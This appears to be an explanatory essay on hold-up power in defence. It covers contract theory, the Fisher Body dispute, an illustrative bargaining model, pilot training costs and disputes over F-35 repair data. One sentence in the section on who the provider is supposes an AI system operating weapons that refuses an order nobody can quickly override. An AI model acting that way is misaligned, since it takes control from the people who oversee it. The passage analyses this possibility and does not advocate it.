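# Hold-up power of armed forces that governments cannot quickly replace

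## What hold-up is and why defence is exposed to it

In economics, hold-up is a demand for better terms that one side of a relationship makes after the other side has committed itself and would lose by leaving. Suppose a government has trained its soldiers, bought its equipment and organised its command around one force. The people who control that force then demand new terms, such as higher pay or a veto over where it may fight. The force has not improved since the first agreement, but refusing would now leave the government without full protection while it builds or hires something else.

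In *The holdup game*, Brooks (2020) traces the word "hold-up" from armed robberies of trains and coaches to an American expression for extortion that stays within the law. Brooks writes that the economist Victor Goldberg revived it in 1976 to describe the position of a customer who can choose among suppliers before the relationship begins but is stuck with one afterwards.

Hold-up starts with an incomplete contract, one that cannot specify what each side must do in every situation, so the parties settle some terms later by bargaining. For example, a contract for air defence can set the number of missile batteries and the hours they stand ready, but it can hardly specify which of two cities the batteries should cover if an enemy attacks both with a weapon nobody had seen when the contract was drafted.

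Hold-up also requires that one side have something to lose. A specific investment is money, training or equipment worth much more with the present partner than with any other. An air force makes one when it trains its ground crews on a single manufacturer's aircraft and stocks that manufacturer's parts. The quasi-rent is the part of the investment's value that would disappear if the relationship ended, and it is what the partner can take through hold-up. If the crews and stocks are worth $100 million a year with the present aircraft and $30 million with any other, the quasi-rent is $70 million a year. The switching cost is the one-off cost of moving to another provider, covering new tools, retrained crews and rewritten software to link the aircraft to the radars. Much of that cost goes on rebuilding what the old investment supplied, so adding it to the quasi-rent would count some of the loss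 twice.

### How economists arrived at the idea

The theory grew out of Ronald Coase's 1937 question of why a firm makes some things itself and buys others. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrated their answer with a printing press. The press costs its owner $4,000 a day in fixed costs and $1,500 to run, and a publisher rents it for $5,500, so the owner just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 for it where it stands. Once the owner has installed the press, the first publisher can cut the rent almost to $3,500 and still use it, taking up to $2,000 a day from the owner. If there were no second publisher, the owner could only move the press elsewhere, which would bring in $1,000 a day after running costs, and the sum at risk would rise to $3,000.

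The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A publisher with a newspaper to bring out and no other press within reach will pay more than the agreed rent, and the press owner need only claim a breakdown or unusual repairs to ask for it. Klein and colleagues concluded that as quasi-rents grow, the cost of contracting rises faster than the cost of common ownership, so one firm tends to own both the press and the newspaper. They also recognised a cheaper safeguard, the prospect of future business. A buyer can pay a premium over cost that is large enough that the supplier would lose more by forfeiting it than it could gain by cheating once. This safeguard fails if both sides know which deal will be their last.

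Oliver Williamson argued that every complex contract is incomplete because people cannot foresee everything. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), describes how a contest among many bidders becomes an exchange between very few parties once the work involves specific assets, and stays that way when the contract comes up for renewal. He had called this the fundamental transformation in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Suppose four firms bid to build a fighter. The winner acquires the tooling and test data, and a generation of pilots learns its cockpit. Ten years later the government wants an upgrade, but the three losers have closed their production lines or would need years to catch up. The original competition, even if it was fair, no longer protects the government. This dependence can arise without anyone intending it, since, as Williamson notes, some of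 it builds up through learning on the job.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and then Hart and John Moore (1990), turned to the effects of ownership. They argued that owning an asset confers residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Because the owner can withhold the asset when the parties renegotiate, the owner expects a better deal and so invests more beforehand. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, applied the argument to public services, with prisons as the main example. In their model, the government and the provider depend at least partly on each other once the service is running. A private owner may then cut costs in ways the contract failed to forbid, while a public employee needs the government's consent. Whether a state should therefore own its forces is a separate question.

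In all these accounts, the extra payment matters less than the investment that nobody makes for fear of having to pay it. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a supplier can spend $8,000 to adapt a unit, raising its value to one customer from $10,000 to $22,000. But the customer can then offer $1,000, so a supplier who foresees this leaves the unit alone. The theory predicts no investment without a contract. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Yao and colleagues use for comparison, 22 of 53 human pairs (41.5 per cent) invested anyway, so people evidently trust each other somewhat more than the theory assumes. A government that trusts its provider less will spend on insurance instead, like the wary publisher described by Klein and colleagues, which pays for standby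 presses it would not otherwise need.

### What sets defence apart

A maker of air-defence systems has only one customer at home, the government, and can sell abroad only where that government allows it, whereas a maker of car bodies can sell to several car companies. Having a single domestic buyer creates risks for both sides. The supplier's risk is to its investments specific to that buyer. In a 1932 letter reprinted in his *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000), Coase worried that a firm equipped to serve one customer is exposed if that customer takes its demand elsewhere or forces down the price. The government's risk is that losing bidders have little income between contracts, so fewer of them remain when it wants an alternative.

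Time also matters more in defence. When Klein and colleagues wrote, newspaper publishers generally owned their presses and book publishers generally did not. They suggested that one reason was haste, since a newspaper cannot wait even a day for another printer, as a book can. A ministry of defence can likewise wait in peacetime, but in the week an invasion begins, its demand for protection rises sharply just when it has the least time to look for alternatives.

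Courts are little help on that timescale. Klein and colleagues point out that a supplier can profit from threatening delay even when the contract is perfectly clear, because the customer suffers until the dispute is resolved. Their example is Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. The courts had still not ruled after nearly three years, which is longer than many wars last, and the customers who settled had accepted substantially less than the contracts promised. A government faces a stranger problem with its own army, because it relies on officers to enforce the orders it gives to officers.

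The economic models also assume that a dismissed supplier goes away, but an armed one may resist dismissal or threaten its replacement. The government then faces danger from the old supplier as well as a gap in protection.

It therefore matters who the provider is, meaning who can make the force act or stand idle. In an army it is the officers, whose power rests on their skill and their troops' obedience. *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (Freeland, 2000) describes how Klein once argued that a skilled workforce rarely holds up its employer, because so many people cannot easily agree to walk out together. This is less reassuring for a government than for a car maker, because armies drill people to act together on command. In a company, the provider is the management that controls the machines, spare parts or source code, and it usually has shareholders and other customers to consider.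 The provider is harder to identify when an AI system operates weapons or plans their use. If the system's developer can switch it off or alter it, the developer is the provider. The system itself is the provider only if it can refuse an order and no one can quickly override the refusal.

### Hold-up, coups, overcharging and refusal on principle

In a hold-up, officers demand better terms from the government but leave it in place because they need it to pay them, whereas in a coup they take over the government and set the terms themselves. Officers can use the threat of a coup to get a pay rise, but a government that buys them off remains in power.

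Overcharging differs from hold-up in its timing and cause. A missile maker without competitors can charge every customer a high price from the first day. Hold-up occurs when a missile maker triples its maintenance fee after the customer has dug the silos, which it could do even if a dozen rivals had bid for the original order. Klein and colleagues stress that a quasi-rent can arise in an open market, and that a monopolist can own equipment that would be worth just as much to somebody else. More bidders will lower the opening price, but they do much less for a government that signed ten years ago.

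Refusal on principle is the hardest to distinguish from hold-up because it can put the government in the same position. Pilots who will not bomb a city, or a company that will not let its software choose targets, may want nothing for themselves, but the government still loses the protection and faces the cost and delay of finding someone else. Money can settle a hold-up, whereas a principled refusal ends when the government withdraws the order or finds a provider who does not object. Outsiders often cannot tell which is happening, and they cannot rely on either side's account, since a provider who wants money has reason to claim a moral objection and a government facing a real objection has reason to call it extortion.

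Economists disagree about how far motive should define hold-up. Williamson defined opportunism as self-interest pursued "with guile". Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, calls this misleading. In his view, hold-up requires only a change the contract did not cover and a reputation too weak to stop one party from using that change to shift gains to itself. Neither party has to lie. Klein's definition suits defence better, since a commander can state his demand openly. It also makes hold-up harder to recognise, because an honest request to share an unexpected cost looks much the same as a hold-up demand.

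### The Fisher Body dispute

The textbook example of hold-up is General Motors' contract with Fisher Body, which built car bodies. In 1919 General Motors bought 60 per cent of Fisher and agreed to buy substantially all its closed bodies from the company for ten years at cost plus 17.6 per cent. Demand for closed cars then soared. According to Klein and colleagues, Fisher refused to put its plants beside General Motors' assembly plants, and by 1924 General Motors found the arrangement intolerable. It bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. Klein later added that Fisher had used wastefully labour-intensive methods, because each extra dollar of wages earned it 17.6 cents.

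The Fisher Body story entered the textbooks before anyone had checked where the plants were. Coase (2000) reported that the body plants Fisher built in 1922 and 1923, in Pontiac, St. Louis, Flint, Lansing, Janesville, Oakland and Buffalo, all stood near General Motors plants. He also found no evidence of deliberate inefficiency, and thought it absurd that General Motors would have promoted the Fisher brothers to its board and executive committee while they were exploiting it. *The Fable of Fisher Body* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2000) likewise found trust between the companies rather than the opportunism described in the standard account. Coase's counter-example was A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee maker of car frames that had much equipment specific to General Motors but stayed independent and on good terms with it for decades.

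Klein now accepts that the plants were in the right places and argues instead that the hold-up occurred in 1922, when General Motors asked for smaller plants next to its own. The contract had not foreseen this request, and Fisher agreed only after General Motors had put up half the capital. The pricing formula stayed the same, so Fisher earned more while investing less of its own money. Brooks, who had been Coase's research assistant and so is not neutral, interprets the same events as two firms sharing a cost that their contract had not assigned. He adds that General Motors was less dependent on Fisher than Klein supposes, because the contract let it buy or build elsewhere if Fisher could not meet its orders. By then the dispute had become heated. Klein had sent Coase a copy of the original contract with a draft of his new paper, and Coase answered with an article that Truth on the Market's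 *Klein v. Coase III* (2007) describes as essentially an attack on Klein's account.

Coase was plainly right about the original story. The 1922 version is still arguable, and it shows why hold-up is hard to identify. A payment made after a quarrel fits hold-up and ordinary bargaining equally well unless someone recorded what each side could have done instead. Large-scale statistics do not solve this problem. Williamson counts more than 800 empirical tests of his wider theory by 2006, most of them favourable, but evidence that firms with specific assets tend to own their suppliers shows only that managers guard against hold-up, not how often anyone attempts it.

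The clearest hold-up in the affair came later, from employees. The Fisher brothers had lost a fortune in the Depression, and Freeland found that in March 1934 they threatened to leave General Motors together unless they received an option on its shares. General Motors had owned their factories for eight years but had never learned to run them, because the brothers kept the body business separate from the rest of the firm. According to a du Pont family letter from that May, most of the executives present thought the demand was "almost a 'hold up'". They still met it, granting options on 100,000 of senior executives' own shares at $40 each. They spread the options over three years to keep the younger brothers in their jobs, and General Motors took over running the body division.

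## How much an indispensable force can demand

General Motors met the Fisher brothers' demand in 1934 because it could not easily do without them. A government may depend on its officers or its only missile supplier in the same way, and bargaining theory gives a rough idea of what it might have to pay them. The illustrative model below combines standard parts of that theory with invented amounts.

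### A simple bargaining model

Suppose a month of full defence is worth v to the government (the protection value), and a substitute needs T months after the provider's refusal before it works as well (the replacement time). With nothing to fill the gap, the government loses vT. If a standby force can supply a fraction r of full defence at once (the reserve share), the loss falls to (1 − r)vT. The government must also pay K, the one-off switching cost. Its total loss if the provider leaves is the break-up cost, D:

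D = (1 − r)vT + K

The provider also loses something by withdrawing, labeled R in the model. Officers who leave give up their pay and pensions and may be less safe if the enemy then invades. A company that withdraws loses a customer. R is harder to estimate for an AI system.

Now suppose the provider demands an extra payment, x, on top of its present terms. If the government pays, it is better off by D − x than it would be after a break-up, and the provider is better off by R + x. The government should therefore accept any demand below D, and the provider would rather take a pay cut smaller than R than leave. That leaves a wide range of possible deals. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two equally skilled bargainers would choose the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. When they are dividing money and neither is especially afraid of risk, this means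 that they gain equally:

D − x = R + x, so x = (D − R)/2

If v = 10, T = 24, K = 40, R = 20 and r = 0, with money in millions of dollars, a break-up costs the government 280 and the provider 20. The provider can demand an extra 130. Compared with a break-up, this payment leaves each side 150 better off, since the government pays 130 to avoid losing 280, and the provider receives 130 and avoids losing 20.

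| Situation | Break-up cost (D) | Extra demand (x) |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve, 24 months to replace | 280 | 130 |
| Half-strength reserve, 24 months | 160 | 70 |
| No reserve, 6 months | 100 | 40 |
| Half-strength reserve, 6 months | 70 | 25 |
| Crisis (v = 50), no reserve, 24 months | 1,240 | 610 |

The reserve and the faster replacement partly substitute for each other. A half-strength reserve cuts the demand by 60 when replacement takes two years but by only 15 when it takes six months. Both are worth far more in a crisis. A government that had prepared both would face a demand of 85 when v rose to 50, less than the unprepared government pays in peacetime. But it would have to prepare them before the crisis, when the sum at stake still looked like 130.

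The provider's leverage disappears only when (1 − r)vT + K ≤ R. In this example, even a full-strength reserve (r = 1) would not eliminate it. The government would still face a switching cost of 40, while the provider would lose 20, so the provider could still ask for 10. The government would also have to reduce the switching cost or increase the provider's loss. When R exceeds D, x becomes negative and the government has the bargaining advantage. If the officers stood to lose 100 and the government had both the reserve and the six-month replacement, it could cut their pay by 15 and they would still stay.

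In laboratory experiments, people use less of their leverage than this rule predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, gave pairs of subjects a sum to divide and unequal amounts to fall back on if they failed to agree. When those amounts changed, the subjects responded about half as much as the theory predicts. If ministers and officers behaved the same way, and treated their present contract as the starting point, the demand of 130 would be closer to 65.

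A government should not count on an indispensable force to demand less than its leverage allows. In Anbarci and Feltovich's *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017), subjects did a repetitive task to earn their fallbacks, the amounts they would receive without a deal. When each could make only a single demand, without seeing the other's, they stayed well short of the predicted split. But subjects used roughly all their leverage when they could exchange offers freely until time ran out and one person's fallback was worth more than half the sum, so that an even split would have cost that person money. Talks between a ministry and its only supplier of air defence look more like this last case, because they are free-form and one side may have a much better fallback.

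### Stopping work and leaving for good

The formula assumes that the relationship ends if the two sides fail to agree. A provider can do something milder, such as keeping the force in barracks during the talks, which changes the calculation.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) gives the standard account of bargaining under delay. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and every refusal delays agreement. If both dislike waiting and each knows how much the other dislikes it, they agree at once, and the more patient player gets more. When offers follow each other quickly, a government that discounts the future at twice its provider's rate gets a third of the pie.

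*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares this model with one in which the players do not mind waiting but fear that the talks will collapse. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, both versions approach Nash's solution, but with different fallbacks. The fallback is what each side gets during the dispute if the worry is delay, and what each side gets after the talks fail if the worry is collapse. The formula (D − R)/2 therefore suits a quarrel that could end in mass resignations that neither side wants.

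Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain that a bargainer's option to walk out affects the deal only if it is better than what the bargainer would get by staying. In that case, the other side has to match it but need not offer more. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) compared this prediction with the common practice of treating every outside option as a fallback, and the prediction performed well.

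Suppose the contract in the example has five years to run, and each month of idleness costs the government 10 and the provider 2. If they split the gain from a return to work equally, the provider gets an extra 4 a month, or 240 over the five years, ignoring interest. Replacing the provider would cost the government 280, so the option to replace it does not lower the price. If replacement took only six months, it would cost 100, and the provider would have to settle for that, which is still two and a half times the 40 in the table. A half-strength reserve would halve the government's loss in each idle month, so the provider could get only 1.5 a month, or 90 in all, even if replacement still took two years.

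These figures depend on how delay hurts each side. Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount for every round without a deal. If the player making the first offer loses less per round, that player gets everything being bargained over. A provider that made the first offer and lost 2 a month could then push a government losing 10 a month to its limit of 280. Nobody can say in general which version fits a real stoppage. The loss of protection looks like a fixed monthly loss, but a minister facing an election may just be impatient.

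The pressure on each side also changes during a stoppage, because the government can start training substitutes on the first day while the strikers use up their savings. Barth's *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining* shows that when strikers' incomes decline during a strike, their outside option affects the wage even if they would never use it. Cramton and Tracy's *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats* (1994) examines strikes in which the parties' losses change at a known date, for example when the firm has trained replacements. If that change comes after 30 days in a three-year contract, the conditions after it have 97 per cent of the weight in the settlement, even if the strike never lasts that long. By the same formula, later conditions in a five-year defence contract have about 88 per cent of the weight if replacement takes six months, but only 54 per cent if it takes two years.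 A government can therefore benefit from a substitute before it is ready, provided it will be ready well before the contract ends.

If both sides knew all these numbers, most of these models would predict an immediate settlement and no stoppage. In Cramton and Tracy's model, the union does not know how much the firm can afford, and a firm that cannot afford much shows this by enduring a strike. In their simulations, a strike that cost the firm a quarter of its output's value lasted 32 days on average. If the cost rose to three-quarters after 30 days, as it might when stocks ran out, the average was 61 days. If replacement workers brought the cost down to 5 per cent, the average was seven days. A provider of armed force may likewise be unsure how badly the government needs protection. A ministry with one month's stock of spare parts might therefore face longer stoppages than a ministry with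 none, and one with substitutes in training might face shorter ones.

An armed force can also reject an offer and keep working. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, treat refusing a deal and stopping work as separate choices, and find that many outcomes are then possible, including strikes before an agreement. Soldiers can go on guarding the border while their officers argue about pay, so the government can infer little from a quiet border about how the talks will end.

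### When a threat is believable

If the provider would lose R by leaving, the government may doubt that it would leave. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) consider a threatener who can act only once and cannot promise to act if the victim refuses, or to hold back if the victim pays. If the threatener would lose anything by acting, the victim can safely refuse and the threat earns nothing. The provider in the example would lose 20 by leaving, so on this reasoning it could extract nothing instead of 130.

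Whether that reasoning applies depends on what happens after the government refuses. If the old contract still covers the work, the provider will go back to it, because its present pay is better than losing 20. If the contract has expired, or the enemy has attacked in a way it never covered, there may be no terms to go back to. The force then stands idle until the two sides agree, and the provider does not have to carry out any threat. The formula is therefore most convincing where no contract covers the work, and much less so when a provider demands more money for work it has already agreed to do.

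A threat to stop work is also more credible than a threat to leave. In the five-year example, a month's stoppage costs the provider 2 and might help it win 240, and the provider can resume work whenever it likes. Leaving for good is costly, can be done only once, and ends the provider's income.

Officers may try to solve this problem by committing themselves in public, such as by swearing to resign unless the government meets their terms. Binmore and colleagues are sceptical that bargainers can often bind themselves like this, and they regard a "final" offer as bluster unless the bargainer would have an interest in standing by it. They also describe a model by the economist Vincent Crawford in which backing down carries a penalty, but neither side knows in advance how large it will be. Both sides may then refuse to back down and fail to agree, and a larger penalty does not necessarily make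 that failure less likely. Officers who publicly commit to a demand may get more money, but they may also end up resigning when nobody wanted them to.

Carrying out a threat can make sense even at a loss if it frightens the next target. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models a lobby or extorter facing a series of officials who cannot tell whether it is the kind that always punishes refusal. It loses something by punishing now, but later officials then give in for less. In the paper's worked example, the lobby loses 1 and the official loses 1.3 from each punishment. The paper's formula implies that, with ten officials to face, even a calculating lobby would punish the first refusal if officials saw just one chance in 1,000 that it was the relentless kind. With two officials left, they would have to put the chance at 77 per cent. With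 only one left, a calculating lobby does not punish, because there is no later official to frighten.

A company that sells the same air-defence system to ten governments has a similar reason to be tough with the first. A national army deals with only one government, although ministers change and their successors remember what happened. The comparison is flawed, though, because the officials in the model cannot avoid the lobby, while another country's defence ministry that sees the company switch off a customer's radars can buy its own elsewhere. Toughness may therefore cost the company more in lost sales than it earns in concessions.

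### Why one payment may lead to another

Paying 130 does not reduce the break-up cost, so if the government does nothing else, the provider can make the same demand a year later. The first payment will also have shown that the demand works. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost the victim much more than that if paying encourages other people to make threats.

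Being able to make repeated demands can also hurt the provider. *Threats and criminal deterrence in several dimensions* observes that a blackmail victim who expects the blackmailer to return will not pay the first time, which discourages blackmail. A provider that wants a large sum now therefore has to persuade the government that it will not demand more later, perhaps by accepting a long contract with fixed rates. But the provider could make its first demand only because a contract could not cover every situation, so a new contract cannot fully guarantee that it won't make another.

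Some providers would gain by leaving, such as a company with a foreign customer willing to pay more. Shavell and Spier find that in this case, if the dealings have a known end, the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat. If the dealings can go on indefinitely, the victim may pay a little at a time, and the prospect of the next payment keeps the threatener from acting. A government that has to pay such a provider should therefore prefer monthly instalments to a lump sum.

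Paying can also give the government time to replace the provider. Suppose it pays the 130 and immediately starts a two-year replacement programme. After a year, with 12 months left and the whole switching cost still to pay, the break-up cost is 160 and the provider can ask for 70. After 18 months it can ask for 40. A provider that expects this has good reason to make its largest demand before the programme starts. It also has less to lose once it expects to be replaced. Governments would do better to start such programmes before a quarrel than in response to one.

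Most providers do not make new demands every year, probably in large part because they want future business. Klein (1996), in *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, adds that the prospect of future business and the contract together prevent hold-ups only until market conditions change too much. Suppose a supplier would lose 200 in later orders if it became known for extortion. It has no reason to risk that loss for a gain of 130, but if a crisis raises the possible gain to 610, it has a reason to do so without being any greedier than before.

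There is some evidence for this from civilian contracts. *Hold-up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points* draws on earlier research into coal, aluminium, petroleum coke and trucking, in which the disadvantaged side tried to get out of contracts when the gains became unevenly divided. None of these buyers faced an invasion, however, so the cases are better evidence of when hold-ups happen than of how large a wartime demand might be.

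### When the provider wants policy instead of money

Officers may want a say over where they fight or whom the government promotes, and a company may want looser export rules. The formula does not fit such demands well, because it assumes that the provider receives the full value of whatever the government gives up. Suppose a veto over foreign deployments would cost the government 100 but be worth only 30 to the officers. If they can demand 130 in cash, they should take it. But officers may be unable to accept a large payment openly, or may care about the deployment more than money. They might then insist on the veto, and the government would grant it, because 100 is less than its break-up cost of 280. The officers would gain 30, and the other 70 would be lost.

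Threats also reduce the payment needed to influence policy. Dal Bó and colleagues give an example in which an official would normally want a payment of 3 to grant a favour. If the official is certain that the lobby will punish a refusal, and the punishment is as bad as losing 1.3, a payment of 1.7 is enough. A contractor could get a rule changed with a modest political donation if ministers also feared delays to their aircraft. The size of a donation is therefore a poor guide to how much pressure ministers were under.

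Some policy demands allow the provider to demand more later. With the half-strength reserve in place, the provider can ask for only 70. Agreeing to disband the reserve looks as if it would cost the government nothing, and may even save money, but once the reserve is gone the provider can ask for 130. A promise never to train anyone else on the equipment would have a similar effect, because it would lengthen the replacement time. A government should therefore be more wary of a request to weaken its alternatives than of a request for more pay, even when the pay rise looks more expensive.

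## What makes a force slow and costly to replace

The bargaining example used invented figures of 24 months and $40 million. Real replacement times range from six weeks for a simple aircraft part to more than ten years for a rocket engine. The longest delays often come from things that looked cheap or ordinary when the government first bought them.

### Trained people

Mattock, Asch and colleagues (2019) studied how large a bonus an air force should pay its pilots to stay, which depends on what a new pilot costs. Their report, *The Relative Cost-Effectiveness of Retaining Versus Accessing Air Force Pilots*, was written for RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US armed forces. Sandboxx News' *How much does it cost to train an Air Force pilot?* (2023) reprints their estimates by aircraft and adjusts them for inflation, so the right-hand column shows the same costs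 at later prices and contains no new research.

| Aircraft | Type | Cost per pilot, 2018 dollars | Cost per pilot, 2023 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-22 | Fighter | $10.9 million | $13.2 million |
| F-35A | Fighter | $10.2 million | $12.3 million |
| B-52 | Bomber | $9.7 million | $11.7 million |
| F-15C | Fighter | $9.2 million | $11.1 million |
| F-16 | Fighter | $5.6 million | $6.8 million |
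| C-17 | Transport | $1.1 million | $1.3 million |

Replacing 100 F-35 pilots would thus add about $1.2 billion to the switching cost, K. That pays for training them to a basic qualification. Pilots need roughly two years of training before they join a squadron, and usually another two or three before they can lead other aircraft into combat.

Money cannot shorten that second stage much, because new pilots learn it by flying with experienced ones. According to the Mitchell Institute's *Want Combat Airpower?* (2025), the US Air Force has been short of about 2,000 pilots for over twenty years, and more than half of the missing pilots are fighter pilots. The institute is an air-power think tank that wants a larger air force, but such a long shortage still suggests that the gap is hard to close. RAND has simulated this bottleneck to estimate how long a newcomer takes to become a flight lead and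 how many newcomers a squadron can turn into experienced pilots each year.

The replacement time therefore depends heavily on how many experienced people leave together. Suppose an air force needs 100 experienced pilots, and each one can train one newcomer every two years. If half of them leave, the air force is back to full strength in two years. If 80 leave, the remaining 20 become 40 after two years and 80 after four, and full recovery takes a little over four and a half years. If 95 leave, it takes more than eight and a half. The doubling rate is invented, but any force that trains its own experts faces a similar pattern, and recovering from a walkout by nearly everyone takes much more than twice as long as recovering from a walkout by half.

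Nuclear submarine crews have the same split between basic training and experience. The US Navy takes about 18 months to teach an enlisted sailor to operate a reactor, first in classrooms and then on a working training plant. A junior officer's course takes a little over a year. A captain, however, has usually served for at least fifteen years, and the Navy has no quicker way to produce one.

Armed forces can recruit surgeons, lawyers and programmers already trained by civilian employers, but no civilian employer trains platoon sergeants or submarine captains. Foreign militaries do, but a foreign veteran would have to learn the equipment, the procedures and often the language, and the government could not easily check the veteran's loyalties. A sergeant with ten years' service also knows things about the unit that no outside recruit would, such as which corporal panics and which radio fails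 in the rain.

When military skills are worth less elsewhere, both the government and the service member lose if the member leaves. A fighter pilot can move to an airline, so the pilot's own loss from leaving, R in the bargaining model, may be small. An infantry sergeant's experience is worth less to other employers, so a sergeant who takes just as long to replace may have less bargaining power.

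### Repair data and the F-35

Equipment takes even longer to replace. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in October 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat nearly fourteen years later, in July 2015. A government that fell out with the company could hardly wait that long for a different aircraft. It would try to keep its existing aircraft flying, and for that it would need technical data: drawings, repair manuals, parts lists and software.

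Buying a jet does not give a government ownership of its data. Contractors usually keep the rights to designs they developed with their own money, and the Pentagon buys whatever further rights it thinks it will need. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how well the Pentagon does this in five programmes. None fully met the Pentagon's own policy on planning for intellectual property, as MeriTalk's *GAO: DOD Struggles to Manage Weapon System IP* reported. The review also found that programme offices spend a great deal of time checking the data contractors deliver. An office can pay for data and learn years later that some of it is missing.

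The F-35 is the best-known case of a military lacking technical data for its own equipment. As of March 2025, the Pentagon still did not own an illustrated parts breakdown of the aircraft, the catalogue that shows where each part goes, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO: Vendor Lock-In and Lack of Data Rights Are Delaying Navy Maintenance*. The services depend on the original manufacturers for approved repairs, and the manufacturers set the price and schedule. The problem is milder for the Virginia-class attack submarine, whose builder or parts suppliers own the data for certain components.

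This dependence covers a large amount of future spending. In a June 2026 report, GAO estimated that keeping the US fleet of F-35s running over its lifetime would cost $1.6 trillion. The Pentagon has over 800 of the jets and plans to buy about 1,700 more, so upkeep would cost around $640 million per aircraft, several times the purchase price. The report also found that only one F-35 in four could perform all its missions. The programme's recovery plan does not address the missing technical data, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the Pentagon had carried out 14 of the 46 recommendations GAO had made on F-35 upkeep since 2014.

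None of this proves that Lockheed Martin or the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, has held anyone up. Jets also stand idle because of a lack of money and factory capacity. GAO also criticised the government's contracts, which let contractors earn part of their bonuses even when availability was below the programme's target. But if a manufacturer demanded new terms, the Pentagon could not simply take the work elsewhere.

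A customer can sometimes copy a part without the vendor's data. In October 2025 the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, held up a fin from the external fuel tank of a Black Hawk helicopter, for which the vendor charged $14,000. CSIS's *Who Controls the Wrench* recounts that Driscoll's team scanned the part, worked out how to make it and printed a prototype for $3,000, all in 43 days. The vendor's pricing power over the fin is therefore limited by the time and money needed to copy it and do any testing the Army requires before it flies. A stealth coating or a flight-control program would be much harder to copy, and an error could kill the pilot.

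In 2025 both chambers of Congress passed versions of a "right to repair" that would have made copying unnecessary by requiring contractors to provide the data troops need to fix their own equipment. The White House backed it, but negotiators removed it from the final defence bill for fiscal 2026, as Fox News' *Trump-backed military right-to-repair plan stripped from Congress' final defense bill* reported. They left a weaker provision, Section 805, which requires the Pentagon to identify gaps in its data rights and work with industry to close them.

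The idea returned in June 2026, when the House Armed Services Committee adopted a stronger version by voice vote. This version would give the government "government purpose rights" to a contractor's data by default, so the Pentagon could use the data itself and pass it to other firms doing government work. A contractor that wanted tighter limits would have to justify them. The committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, warned that many companies would rather protect their designs than sell to the Pentagon (Breaking Defense, *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language*, 2026). Pat Harrigan, one of the amendment's sponsors, answered that it exempts commercial products and seizes no patents or trade secrets.

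The Senate's bill contains a similar rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objects that contractors would need "clear and convincing evidence" to keep tighter control, and prefers another House proposal for a mediator and an ombudsman. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps' second-in-command wrote that contractors' limits on repair data were causing "significant" problems. The two chambers had not settled the matter by mid-November, when Newsroom America's *House Shelves Hegseth Impeachment as 'Right to Repair' Fight Looms Over NDAA* (2026) reported new industry lobbying.

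Critics usually underestimate the companies' argument. ITIF's *Defense Right-to-Repair Proposals Shouldn’t Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025), from a technology-policy think tank, argues that firms will invest less in defence if the government can take what they developed with private money. That is hold-up by the customer, the danger Coase described in 1932. The objection is much weaker when a contract states the rule before the company invests, because the company can then raise its price or decline the work. It is strongest for equipment already in service, for which the government also most needs the data.

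### Why a low first price is no protection

Williamson observed that firms that lose the first contract may be unable to compete for the next. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys the economics of switching costs and shows how bidders allow for this when they set their first price.

Their simplest model has two identical firms and one customer, who buys in two periods. Supplying the customer costs a firm c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and switching firms between periods would cost the customer s. Neither firm can commit in advance to a second-period price. After one firm makes the first sale, its rival can charge no less than c₂ without losing money, and the customer would also have to pay s to switch. The first firm can therefore charge almost c₂ + s. Both firms anticipate this, so they compete for the first sale until its price falls to c₁ − s.

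Suppose an aircraft costs $100 million to build and $60 million to maintain, and changing suppliers would cost $40 million. The winning firm sells the aircraft for $60 million, a loss of $40 million, and then charges $100 million for maintenance. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains followed by ripoffs". The supplier takes more here than under the bargaining formula, which gives it only about half of the customer's loss, because here it sets the price without bargaining.

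In this model, lock-in does not harm the customer. The customer pays $160 million in total, exactly what the aircraft and its upkeep cost to supply, because the early discount offsets the later overcharge. Even a customer that never thinks ahead gets the discount, because the firms anticipate the later overcharge when they set the early price. A government could reasonably accept being locked in on those terms.

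The protection fails if the cost of changing suppliers rises after the sale. Suppose a war makes a gap in air cover so dangerous that changing suppliers would cost the government $400 million. The supplier can then charge up to $460 million for maintenance. If nobody foresaw the war, the bidders gave a discount of only $40 million, and the government ends up paying $520 million for something that cost $160 million to supply. The minister who signs the contract can also take credit for the discount and leave a successor to pay for the maintenance.

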